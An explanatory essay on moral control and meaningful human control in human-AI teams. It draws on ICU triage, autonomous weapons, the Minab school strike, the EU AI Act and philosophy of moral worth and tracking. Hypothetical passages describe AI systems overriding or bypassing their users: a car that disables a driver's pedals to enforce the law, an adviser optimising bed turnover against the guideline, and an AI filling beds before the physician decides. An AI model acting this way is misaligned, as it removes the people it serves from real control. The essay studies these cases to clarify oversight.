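# Moral control in human-AI teams and how it might be measured

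## What is moral control, and why is it asked of teams of people and AI?

Moral control is a person's capacity to make a team of people and AI systems act on that person's moral values or reasons. The term comes from research on how people can stay responsible for decisions they share with machines. Moral control requires more than including a human in the process or having the team follow its rules. Most of the work concerns medicine, war and emergency response, where decisions can determine who is helped or harmed.

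Suppose a hospital in a pandemic has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, one old and fit, the other young and unfit. The hospital's guideline gives younger patients priority over older ones and fitter patients priority over less fit ones, but it does not rank age against fitness. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) use this example to show that guidelines do not settle every case. Now suppose that an AI system has processed both files and recommends the younger patient, and that the physician, with more patients arriving, agrees.

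The physician and the AI adviser are a human-AI team, which many papers call a human-agent team. Such a team has one or more people and one or more AI agents that share a task and divide its decisions. The standard requirement for such a team is meaningful human control, which means that people have enough control over an automated system for it to be fair to hold them responsible for what the system does. Van den Bosch and colleagues split meaningful human control into three components.

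Subjective control is the control the physician feels. It tends to suffer when the physician has no time to examine the advice, or when the agent behaves quite differently from how the physician thought it had been instructed. Normative control is the capacity to make the team comply with rules issued by an outside authority, here the triage guideline. The guideline settles very little in this case, since a physician could defend either choice under it. Moral control is the capacity to make the team act on the physician's own values. A physician who thinks a patient's remaining years of life should count most can accept the advice with a clear conscience. One who thinks age should never count would have to reject it, and has moral control only if rejecting it is a real possibility.

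Van den Bosch and colleagues argue that personal values matter because guidelines seldom give unambiguous directions, so people have to rely on what they themselves think is right. An earlier paper from the same group, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), adds that people can be dishonest or disloyal without breaking the law, so a team that complies with every rule may still behave badly.

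One component of moral control can be present without the others. A physician may feel fully in charge while approving whatever the adviser recommends. A team may comply with a guideline without anyone having made it do so, so Van den Bosch and colleagues treat compliance as only weak evidence of normative control. A team's decisions can likewise match a physician's values by luck, which is a large part of why moral control is hard to measure. Van den Bosch's group has tried to measure it in a simulated triage task by comparing the team's decisions with values that each participant had stated beforehand.

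### From weapons to hospitals

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arms control. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) traces it to a briefing paper for a 2014 international meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. In the paper, the British campaign group Article 36 argued that international law and the practice of states already contain an expectation that people control when, where and how weapons are used, and that autonomous weapons could erode that expectation.

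In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out three ethical worries behind the phrase. The first is the practical worry that robots of the near future would not be able to tell combatants from civilians, or judge whether an attack is proportionate, as the law of war requires. The second is that, as a matter of principle, no machine should decide whether a person lives or dies, however good it gets. The third is that if an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, there may be nobody whom it is fair to punish, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap.

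The worry about blame applies most easily to civilian life, because it does not depend on anyone meaning to kill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the driver who died in 2016 after a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues listed driving, health care and pandemic triage among the fields where meaningful human control mattered. Researchers have since applied the concept to firefighting, where a team may have to decide whether anyone goes into a burning building.

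The phrase has spread faster than agreement on what it means, and states have not agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares four definitions that organisations proposed between 2014 and 2017. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a quick way to call off the attack. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, tested weapons, and trained operators. It did not require that anyone be able to intervene once the weapon is on its way. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, thinks requiring the power to intervene is too narrow and proposes a looser test, under which control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability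 to understand and shape its outcomes".

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead asked what control must be like for responsibility to make sense. They proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and tracing requires at least one person to understand the system and their own responsibility for what it does. Van den Bosch and colleagues base their notion of moral control on tracking, but replace relevant moral reasons with the person's own values. These are not obviously the same, and it is still disputed whether a person's values must also be sound for acting on them to count as moral control.

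### Having the last word

The literature on weapons gives several reasons to think that making the final decision, as the physician did in the triage case, is not enough for moral control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from two defence analysts the example of a person whose whole task is to press a button, by reflex, whenever a light goes on. The person is present and nothing happens without the press, but they have neither the information nor the options to steer the process. Someone may also make a large causal difference and still lack control, if they cannot respond properly under the circumstances or have no idea what the system can do.

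Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for a NATO meeting, use the term "nominal human control" for the extreme version. An organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure the way the front of a car takes the force of a crash. What this person lacks is enough time, understanding or ability to affect what the system does. An earlier NATO team had broken human control down into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

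- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- the ability to change the system's behaviour, in real time or in advance;
- time to decide and to step in;
- an accurate understanding of the situation;
- an understanding of the system, including where its information comes from and how good it is;
- the ability to predict what the system will do.

The physician could easily fail on nearly any of these. With more patients waiting, a minute may be enough to read the recommendation but not to weigh it against the files. The files may leave out something that would have changed the physician's mind. The adviser may be based on data from the first weeks of the pandemic, and a physician who doesn't know that will trust it too much. Or the AI system may have filled the other beds an hour earlier, so that the morally important choice had already been made. In each case the physician signs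 off on the decision, but an outsider can learn little from the signature about whose judgement produced it.

For similar reasons, DiNapoli wants the US Department of Defense to stop using the phrase "human in the loop". Whether someone is in the loop depends on how the process is defined, and anyone can define it differently. With adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and distance, the driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but merely watching over it ("on the loop") if the process is managing speed and distance, even though the car and driver are the same. DiNapoli also holds that control without understanding is illusory, and gives the example of an intelligence analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. The analyst controls the input, which falls far short of controlling which ten places the platform selects.

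A person who is absent at the moment of decision may still have control, however. Links to a machine can fail, and some defensive systems have to react faster than any person could. Boardman and McNeish point out that control may then have to be exercised beforehand, through limits on where and when the system acts and instructions for foreseen situations. Van der Waa and colleagues likewise accept that agents in triage may make every decision themselves, provided that the results fit the guidelines and people's moral values, and that the people who instructed the agents experience control. This standard is generous, but it depends heavily on how well people can state their values in advance.

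Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If an organisation names a responsible person without ensuring that the person has these, it has only chosen someone to blame, and a court may well not hold that person criminally responsible.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Amnesty International says the weapon was probably a US-made Tomahawk missile, and that it hit the school individually during an attack on 12 other structures in the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. In September, *UN mission finds reasonable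 grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reported that a United Nations mission had reached that finding about US actions in Iran.

The US military planned strikes in this campaign with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest and rank targets. Its role in this strike is disputed.

The reports all describe outdated intelligence. The school building was once part of the military compound, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on a preliminary inquiry, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command, which was running the war. An analyst had noticed the change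 as early as 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to US press reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

Accounts of the AI's role differ. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human intelligence work. They said the compound would have been on a target list that the US had built over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike but had little reason to doubt it because their information was old. By September, press accounts of an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian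 harm. The headline of one account, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), goes further than those reported findings. 凤凰网 reported that some Central Command staff had apparently expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, while a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since relying too heavily on software is also a human mistake. But they have different implications for moral control. Military experts told Albergotti that the school would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. If that is right, the procedure already included the moral reason against the strike, but it did not affect the outcome because the reviewers lacked one fact. In that case, neither better values nor a veto would have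 helped them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a worse account from CNN's sources, who said that the military's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the officials made a choice for which they can be held responsible.

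Nobody outside the government can yet tell which account is closer to the truth. The Associated Press (2026) found in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, and O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November. Speaking of such targeting systems in general, Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review what they are about to strike.

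### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems that serve only military purposes, so it would not have applied to Minab. It does apply to the hospital, because its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, along with the dispatch of firefighters. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system.

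None of this is binding yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

It is harder to establish whether people oversee a system "effectively", because Article 14 gives no measure of whether oversight works. It lists abilities that the overseer should have, most of them close to NATO's dimensions, but leaves out time to decide. Its stated aim is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is nearer to normative control than to moral control. In 2021, Van der Waa and colleagues found very few, if any, concrete measures of meaningful human control. Four years later, Van den Bosch and colleagues still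 saw no shared definition and no testable requirements that an engineer could build to. A hospital could give its physicians training, readable output and an override button, and still have no accepted way of showing that their judgement affected who got the bed.

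## How does exercising moral control differ from following rules?

A triage team can comply with its guideline for weeks without anyone on the team judging what is right, and its records would look the same as those of a team led by a thoughtful physician. Such a team is sometimes following the rule, which here means doing what the guideline prescribes because the guideline prescribes it, without judging whether it fits the case. At other times, the team does what the guideline prescribes for some other reason.

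### Compliance without judgement

Suppose a hospital's AI adviser ranks patients by how soon each is likely to free a bed, because management wants quick turnover. Younger and fitter patients tend to recover sooner, so the ranking nearly always agrees with the triage guideline, which favours them for other reasons. One night the adviser ranks an old man who will probably die within two days above a young woman who would recover after three weeks on a ventilator. The adviser is still working as designed. It never followed the guideline, and its rankings usually agreed with it only because the patients likely to free a bed soonest were usually the ones the guideline favoured.

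A team may also obey a rule in a case where the rule should not apply. The official Dutch guidelines, which Van den Bosch and colleagues simplified for their triage experiment, give a health-care worker who caught the virus at work a stronger claim to a bed than an otherwise similar patient who did not. But a nurse might have caught it on her last shift before retiring. The rule gives no reason to prefer her if its purpose is to get staff back to the wards, but it applies in full if its purpose is to reward people for the risks they took. A physician has to judge what the rule is for before knowing whether to use it here, whereas software that checks the nurse's profession and place of infection will favour her either way.

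The guideline also doesn't cover some cases, such as the choice between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one, but the team still has to fill the bed. If the physician has no view and takes whoever is at the top of the screen, the order of the list determines who gets it. If an AI agent is working alone on instructions it received beforehand, Van den Bosch and colleagues expect it to improvise once the instructions run out. In practice, the choice could then depend on a tie-breaker that a programmer picked for convenience. Both outcomes are compatible with the guideline.

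However, a person can exercise judgement and still leave a decision to chance. A physician who tosses a coin because they have concluded that two patients have equal claims has judged the case, whereas nobody judged the case when the choice simply followed the order of the list.

### Acting for the right reasons

Philosophers have long worried about accidental compliance. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child. The merchant treats his customers honestly, but Kant denies that he acts from duty, because he keeps his prices fair for the good of his business. Such conduct agrees with the moral law only in a "contingent and precarious" way, because a motive with no moral content will sometimes produce right actions but more often wrong ones. The adviser that cares only about turnover is unreliable for the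 same reason.

Arpaly (2002) argues in *Moral Worth* that a person deserves moral praise for a right action only if they did it for the reasons that make it right. Suppose an invisible hand made the profit motive lead reliably to right actions. Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest for the sake of profit, would then never cheat anyone, but his honesty would still seem accidental because he doesn't respond to the reasons that make fair pricing right. Arpaly compares him with someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a good novel. If this is correct, perfect compliance would not be enough to show moral judgement either. Even if an adviser built for quick turnover agreed with the guideline about every patient it met, the agreement would be a coincidence.

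Arpaly writes about moral worth, the extent to which a person deserves praise or blame for an action. This is separate from whether the action was right. Two people can give the same sum to Oxfam, for example, one out of compassion and the other because an accountant advised it. Moral control differs from moral worth because it is a capacity, which a physician could have and use badly. But both depend on why something happened as well as on what happened, so much of the argument about moral worth also applies to moral control.

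Wanting to do the right thing doesn't settle the matter. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron, who sees nothing wrong with killing in general but thinks it wrong to kill another Jew. He badly wants Tamara dead, but she is Jewish, and he holds back because he wants to do what is right. He does the right thing, and his reason for it is a bad one. (Whether acting on values like Ron's could count as moral control is a separate dispute.)

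Huckleberry Finn is the opposite case. He believes that helping Jim escape from slavery amounts to stealing, resolves to turn him in, and then finds he can't. On the reading Arpaly favours, Huckleberry has come to see Jim as a person like himself, without ever putting the thought into words, and he deserves praise because he acts on it. This is a problem for any measure of moral control that begins by asking people what they value. Huckleberry would have given the wrong answer, and researchers who compared his conduct with his answers would conclude that he had lost control of himself.

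*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits, 2010) defends a view close to Arpaly's. Fearnley, a later contributor, quotes Markovits's definition that an action is morally worthy if and only if the reasons that moved the person coincide with the reasons that justify the action. Fearnley wants to add counterfactuals, or facts about what would have happened in different circumstances, which would bring the view closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

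Markovits set out to define moral worth in a way that people could accept whatever moral theory they hold. But the definition has implausible implications for utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they do overall. Markovits counts this against utilitarianism, while utilitarians may well count it against the definition. The disagreement matters in triage because many physicians think the whole task is to do the most good with the beds available. A test of moral control that relied on Markovits's definition might not treat these physicians fairly.

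Not everyone accepts that a person has to act on the particular reasons that make an action right. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes two views of what makes an action morally worthy. On the first, held by Arpaly and Markovits among others, the person must do it because of the features that make it right, such as the years of life it saves. On the second, the person must do it because it is right. The difference matters for a physician who follows a guideline in the sincere belief that doing so is right, but who has no idea why it favours the patients it does. The second view can give this physician full credit, while Arpaly's view gives less than full credit.

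### Taking a machine's word for it

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes a variant of Kant's shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because someone told him it was right. His action is right and his motives may be good, but in Hills's view the action has no moral worth because he did not choose it for the reasons that make it right. A physician who accepts an AI system's recommendation because it is usually right is in a similar position.

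Hills uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim that comes without reasons. Relying on other people for facts is uncontroversial, and a physician can trust an adviser's report of each patient's chance of survival as far as the adviser is accurate. But a bare recommendation to treat the younger patient combines such facts with a moral judgement about how much age should matter relative to fitness. A physician who sees only the recommendation can't tell how much of it rests on fact and how much on moral judgement.

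Someone who defers in this way lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right. Hills treats it as a set of abilities. A physician who understands why the younger patient should have the bed can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can conclude that she should have the bed from the fact that she has many more years to live, and can supply that reason if told only the conclusion. They can also do both for similar but not identical patients. This last ability matters most on a busy ward, because someone who knows only the verdict on one patient has no basis for deciding about the next.

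Hills's account may require too much explanation. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account cannot accommodate what people learn from first-hand experience. A nurse with thirty years in intensive care might repeatedly pick out the right patient without being able to say why. On Sliwa's view, an interview designed to test the abilities Hills describes would underrate this nurse.

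Philosophers also disagree about whether anything is wrong with moral deference. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony yields at most knowledge, never understanding, but points out that this makes relying on it less than ideal, not bad. Sreenivasan goes further in *A plea for moral deference* and rejects the assumption, common even among defenders of deference, that there is something suspect about taking moral advice that needs to be explained away. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) finds that all the major arguments against deference fail, including the one from understanding, but offers a new argument for a moderate version of their conclusion.

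Two objections concern moral worth. Sliwa, in *Praise without Perfection*, starts from the thought that someone who doesn't know what to do had better find out, and that asking for advice is sometimes the best way. Sliwa argues that this causes serious trouble for accounts on which only people who act on right-making reasons deserve praise. Markovits, as Hills reports, holds that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence they have. If a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, the patient has a good reason to take it and can act well on that reason without knowing any pharmacology. The objection is that moral advice should be no different. Hills replies that this makes it hard to see any difference between the doctor, who responds to evidence about the drug, and the patient, who responds only to the doctor.

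Hills allows children to defer, as well as adults with good reason to distrust their own judgement. Hills compares moral understanding with temperance. A virtuous person has one glass of wine and stops, but some people would fail to stop at one and should not try.

Moral control depends less on whether deference is respectable than on whose judgement shapes the decision. A physician who defers to an adviser on a moral question may be acting wisely and may save more lives, but the physician's own values have no influence on that question unless they were the reason for trusting this adviser over another. It would help if the adviser gave its reasons. Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony with reasons can pass on understanding as well as a verdict. A physician who learns that the adviser preferred the younger patient because of her remaining years of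 life can agree or disagree with that reason, given enough time to consider it.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Many philosophers think that no guideline could cover every case correctly. If one could, the difference between following it and judging well would hardly matter for patients. Even Kant, who thought that reason supplies the moral law without help from experience, added that people need judgement sharpened by experience to tell where it applies. John McDowell went further in 1979, writing that however subtle the code, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy denies that general principles play any part in moral judgement, which he thinks always responds to the particulars of the case.

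Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use this idea to argue against autonomous weapons. As John Danaher lays out their argument in the blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could codify it, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles. The argument holds that moral judgement cannot be codified, so such machines cannot exercise it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser intend this to apply in principle to all future AI, as well as to the systems of 2015. They take no position on whether moral judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom or a capacity for wide reflection, and maintain only that a programmed machine cannot have what it requires. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions*, similarly concludes that autonomous weapons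 cannot be full ethical agents because of the restrictions of their coding.

Danaher thinks the argument's weak point is the claim that a machine needs a code. Machine learning lets a system infer principles from a large set of examples without a programmer writing them down. The objection has become much stronger since 2015, because today's language models learn this way, but it does not show that they exercise moral judgement. A system that learned from a hospital's past triage decisions might have learned the physicians' reasons, or it might have learned something that merely correlated with them, such as how soon each patient left. In the second case, the system would be like Kant's merchant, and its designers might not find out until an unusual patient came in.

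The argument does have force against systems that work from explicit instructions, as the agents in the triage experiment did. They applied the guideline through a scoring formula, and in two of the three team designs they also had a simple model of the participant's values. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to capture human decision making in the numbers an agent needs. If so, people who instruct an agent and then leave it to decide alone can pass on only part of their judgement, however carefully they prepare.

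Another reply to Purves and colleagues is that a machine without moral judgement might still do better than people who have it. Danaher gives the example of a soldier who judges soundly but is slow and makes mistakes in the field, and so chooses a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time. A machine that cannot use moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time, so it is unclear whether an army should prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision and moral mistakes, and concede that machines may make fewer of the first two. They answer that the ethics of war requires combatants to act for the right reasons as well as to hit the right targets, but accept that better results could sometimes outweigh this requirement.

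That answer is less convincing in a hospital, where most patients would probably choose the 5 per cent. They would have a good case for giving up some moral control in exchange for fewer mistakes, but a hospital that does this should not also tell the public that its physicians' moral judgement decides who gets the beds.

### When obeying is the moral choice

Following a rule can also be a deliberate choice. A physician may think hard about the guideline and decide to obey it even where their own view of a patient differs. They might think it unfair for a patient's chances to depend on who is on duty. Families can also find out in advance what a published rule will mean for them, but they can't predict the judgement of a physician they don't know. And a physician who knows that tired people tend to favour patients like themselves has a reason to distrust their own strong feelings about who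 deserves the bed.

Hills borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Jones that fits this last worry. Peter is committed to being neither sexist nor racist, but he is bad at recognising subtle cases and often can't see the reasons even after others point them out. Jones thinks he should take the word of the women who tell him that certain men are sexist. A physician with a similar blind spot might do better to accept the guideline.

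Some writers on weapons take this idea much further. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* discusses the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal to build robots that behave better than the average human soldier. That standard looks rather low given the war crimes that, according to an Army study, US troops in Iraq admitted or observed. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) argues that the values behind the rule of law are a reason to let machines formulate, administer and enforce the law. A hospital needs only the more modest claim that a decent person can have moral reasons to bind themselves to a rule.

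I find no conflict here with Kant, for whom duty is respect for a law that we lay upon ourselves.

 

A physician who follows a guideline for a moral reason, such as its fairness, is exercising moral judgement about the rule instead of about the patient. Whether this amounts to moral control depends on whether that judgement could still change what the physician does. Suppose two physicians make the same decisions under a guideline, one because it is fair and the other because it is the guideline. If the hospital rewrote it to favour the families of its donors, the first would refuse to follow it, provided the team's design allowed this, and the second would carry on as before.

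Another advantage of rules is that outsiders can check whether a team has followed them. If McDowell is right that no code captures good judgement, no answer key captures it either. A physician who departs from a guideline may have noticed something it leaves out, or may just dislike the patient, and can appeal to "clinical judgement" in both cases.

Checking compliance also takes judgment. In the triage experiment, keeping a patient with severe symptoms out of intensive care could violate the guideline because it withholds essential care. Sending a patient with moderate symptoms there could violate it too, because a sicker patient might arrive later and find no bed. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore had to ask an expert in medical triage to judge case by case which decisions complied. An expert on compliance can at least work from a text, whereas someone asked whether a physician judged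 well has only the case, the physician's explanation and their own moral views.

### Which cases can tell the two apart?

How much a team's decisions can reveal about whether the physician is exercising moral control or just following rules depends on which patients arrive. Suppose a physician believes that fitter patients should come first, that age should never count, and that between equally fit patients the one who arrived first should have the bed. When the triage guideline and these values recommend the same patient, the decision can't show which of them the physician acted on. Conflict cases, in which the two recommend different patients, are the most informative, and researchers can build experiments around them. Even in these cases, a decision that goes against the guideline is easier to interpret than one that follows it, because a physician with full moral control may still choose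 to obey.

| Case | Two patients, one bed | Guideline favours | Physician's values favour | What the team's decision can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and values agree | Same age, one fitter than the other | The fitter patient | The fitter patient | If the fitter patient gets the bed, almost nothing: obedience, judgement and luck all lead there. If the other one does, neither the rule nor the physician's values decided. |
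| Rule silent | One older and fit, one younger and unfit | Neither | The older, fit patient | If the older patient gets the bed, there is some evidence of moral control, since the rule cannot explain the choice. But a coin would agree half the time, and an adviser's tie-breaker might agree every time. |
| Rule and values conflict | Equally fit, the older one arrived first | The younger patient | The older patient | If the older patient gets the bed, the evidence is strongest, though a slip or some other influence could have the same result. If the younger one does, the physician may have lacked control, obeyed without thinking, or decided that the rule deserved respect. |

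## Whose moral reasons must the team respond to?

Suppose a team gives the bed to the older patient because the physician thinks order of arrival matters more than age. The physician's values shaped the decision, but perhaps other values should have. The patients, the hospital's managers, the people who wrote the guideline and the programmers who built the adviser all have moral reasons too. The physician may also be wrong about what matters. Most of the relevant theory began as an account of how people control their own actions, with no machine involved.

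### Guidance control

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza (2012) describe what they call guidance control. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action if the action comes from the person's own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. A mechanism here is the way a decision comes about, such as ordinary deliberation, hypnosis or a craving.

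In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) uses two cars to distinguish two kinds of control. In the first car, everything works, and the driver turns right but could have turned left. In the second, the driver also turns right, but the steering has a hidden fault that would have made the car veer right in the same way if the driver had tried to go anywhere else. The driver never tries, so the fault never comes into play. Fischer holds that this driver still guides the car to the right, although it could not have gone left. The power to send the car elsewhere is a further kind of control, regulative control, and he argues that moral responsibility does not require it.

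Responding to reasons involves both recognising them and acting on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out how much of each the theory demands. With the mechanism held fixed, the person must recognise sufficient reasons to act differently in a range of possible circumstances, and that range must form an understandable pattern. Someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket fails this test if they would recognise that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is. The demand for action is much weaker. The person need only recognise such a reason, and act differently because of it, in one possible circumstance. Fischer and Ravizza defend this weaker demand by claiming that a mechanism that can react to one reason to act differently can react to all of them, but many critics reject that claim.

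Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help and knows that helping is right, but can't go out to act on that reason.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Brainwashed people fail this condition even if they respond to reasons very well. By contrast, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result. The same presumably goes for a physician who knowingly adopts a crude adviser.

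### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account to machines using an idea from cognitive science, that people can think with tools as well as with their brains. If so, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, and the conditions for guidance control apply to people and machines together.

The condition about reasons becomes "tracking", a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's view, a belief is knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For example, a television viewer leaves the Wimbledon final when Federer is about to beat Nadal, comes back to see him serving for the match, and switches off, believing he has won. Federer did win, so the belief is true. But rain had interrupted play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final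 between the same players. The viewer would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost, and so doesn't know that he won.

An image classifier can go wrong in the same way. One system seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

Tracking applies to the facts that matter to the decision as well as to people's moral reasons. An adviser that would keep recommending the younger patient after the physician's reasons had changed fails to track those reasons, however often the two agreed before. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. So the output of a system that tracks a physician's reasons should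 not change with things that are not reasons, such as the order of names on a screen.

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the ownership condition becomes a tracing condition. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink when they knew they would be driving. The account extends this to groups by requiring one person, whether a designer or a user, to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The group has all the understanding required, but no single person does, so the system is outside meaningful human control.

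Treating the machine as part of the mechanism seems to change the verdict on Fischer's second car. The driver's deliberation responded to reasons, but the steering did not. If the steering is part of the mechanism, the mechanism would have turned the car right whatever the driver's reasons were, so it fails the tracking condition. Likewise, a physician who never tries to use an override button, and doesn't know that someone has disconnected it, might have guidance control over the approval while the team is not under meaningful human control.

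Under the definition of tracking, the reasons must be human, but they may be those of operators, designers, legislators or policy-makers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think, for instance, that a self-driving car should always obey the traffic rules but need not follow a driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of them. A triage team that applies its guideline mechanically could therefore be under the meaningful human control of the people who wrote the guideline. Van den Bosch and colleagues do not count this as moral control, because they require the team to act on the values of the person in it.

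Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to settle this question explicitly for each system. They propose that designers specify a "moral operational design domain", the range of situations in which a system ought to operate, as well as those in which it can. People can use a hammer to injure someone, for example, but they ought not to. To set these limits, designers have to state which people and which of their reasons are relevant, which the proposal leaves them to work out.

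### Near and distant reasons

Even one person usually has several reasons for the same action. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arrange these reasons on a scale from near to distant. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses this scale as one way to decide which reasons a system should track. A driver turning right may intend to leave the motorway in order to get home, and may want to get home for an early night in the hope of doing well at work. Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to what the car does. Values and norms are more distant, and some of them, such as traffic laws, belong to society more than to the driver.

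A system can track a near reason but fail to track a distant one, as in the 2016 crash of a car on autopilot that did not detect a truck against the sky. The car steered itself, as the driver wanted, and would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car could not act on that because it had missed the truck and could not detect that he was not going to step in. A car that detected his inattention could have slowed down and pulled over. So more automation can sometimes give people more control, if it helps the machine act on what they want most.

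The same failure is possible in hiring. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an employer who uses AI to score applicants' video interviews. The system applies the employer's pass mark exactly. The employer also hopes for a more diverse staff, but the system learned what a good applicant looks like from the company's existing employees and may well keep choosing people like them.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate a possible policy in which a car acts on a near reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. They imagine Lucy, who insists on driving herself through thick fog. Her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because she would rather get home safely than keep going straight. John comes upon the same accident and wants to drive on. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to help the victims, because the law requires it.

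In both cases a distant reason overrides a near one, but only Lucy's car acts on the driver's own distant reason. John's car imposes society's reason on him, which is closer to normative control. Another policy could leave drivers more freedom, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which policy to choose. The scale can help a designer see a conflict between reasons, but a reason's distance from the action doesn't show whose reason it is or whether it is a good one.

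### What moves a person and what counts in favour

Intentions, plans and values are all things that people have in mind. In 2022 Herman Veluwenkamp objected that "reason" has another meaning, and that the difference matters for what engineers build. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act.

When someone makes a mistake, the reason that moves them differs from the reason that would justify their action. A physician may refuse a patient the bed because she believes he has only weeks to live, when in fact the laboratory has mixed up two files. Her belief moved her, but the fact that would have justified the refusal didn't exist. Another physician may have every fact right and refuse a patient because she was born abroad, which is true but does nothing to justify the refusal.

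Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are meant to explain why people who are hypnotized or addicted lack control. Such people still have motivating reasons. An addict, for example, wants a high and believes that the drug will bring it, but can't act on the good reasons for stopping. Much of tracking's appeal comes from these theories, so on this argument a machine should track normative reasons too.

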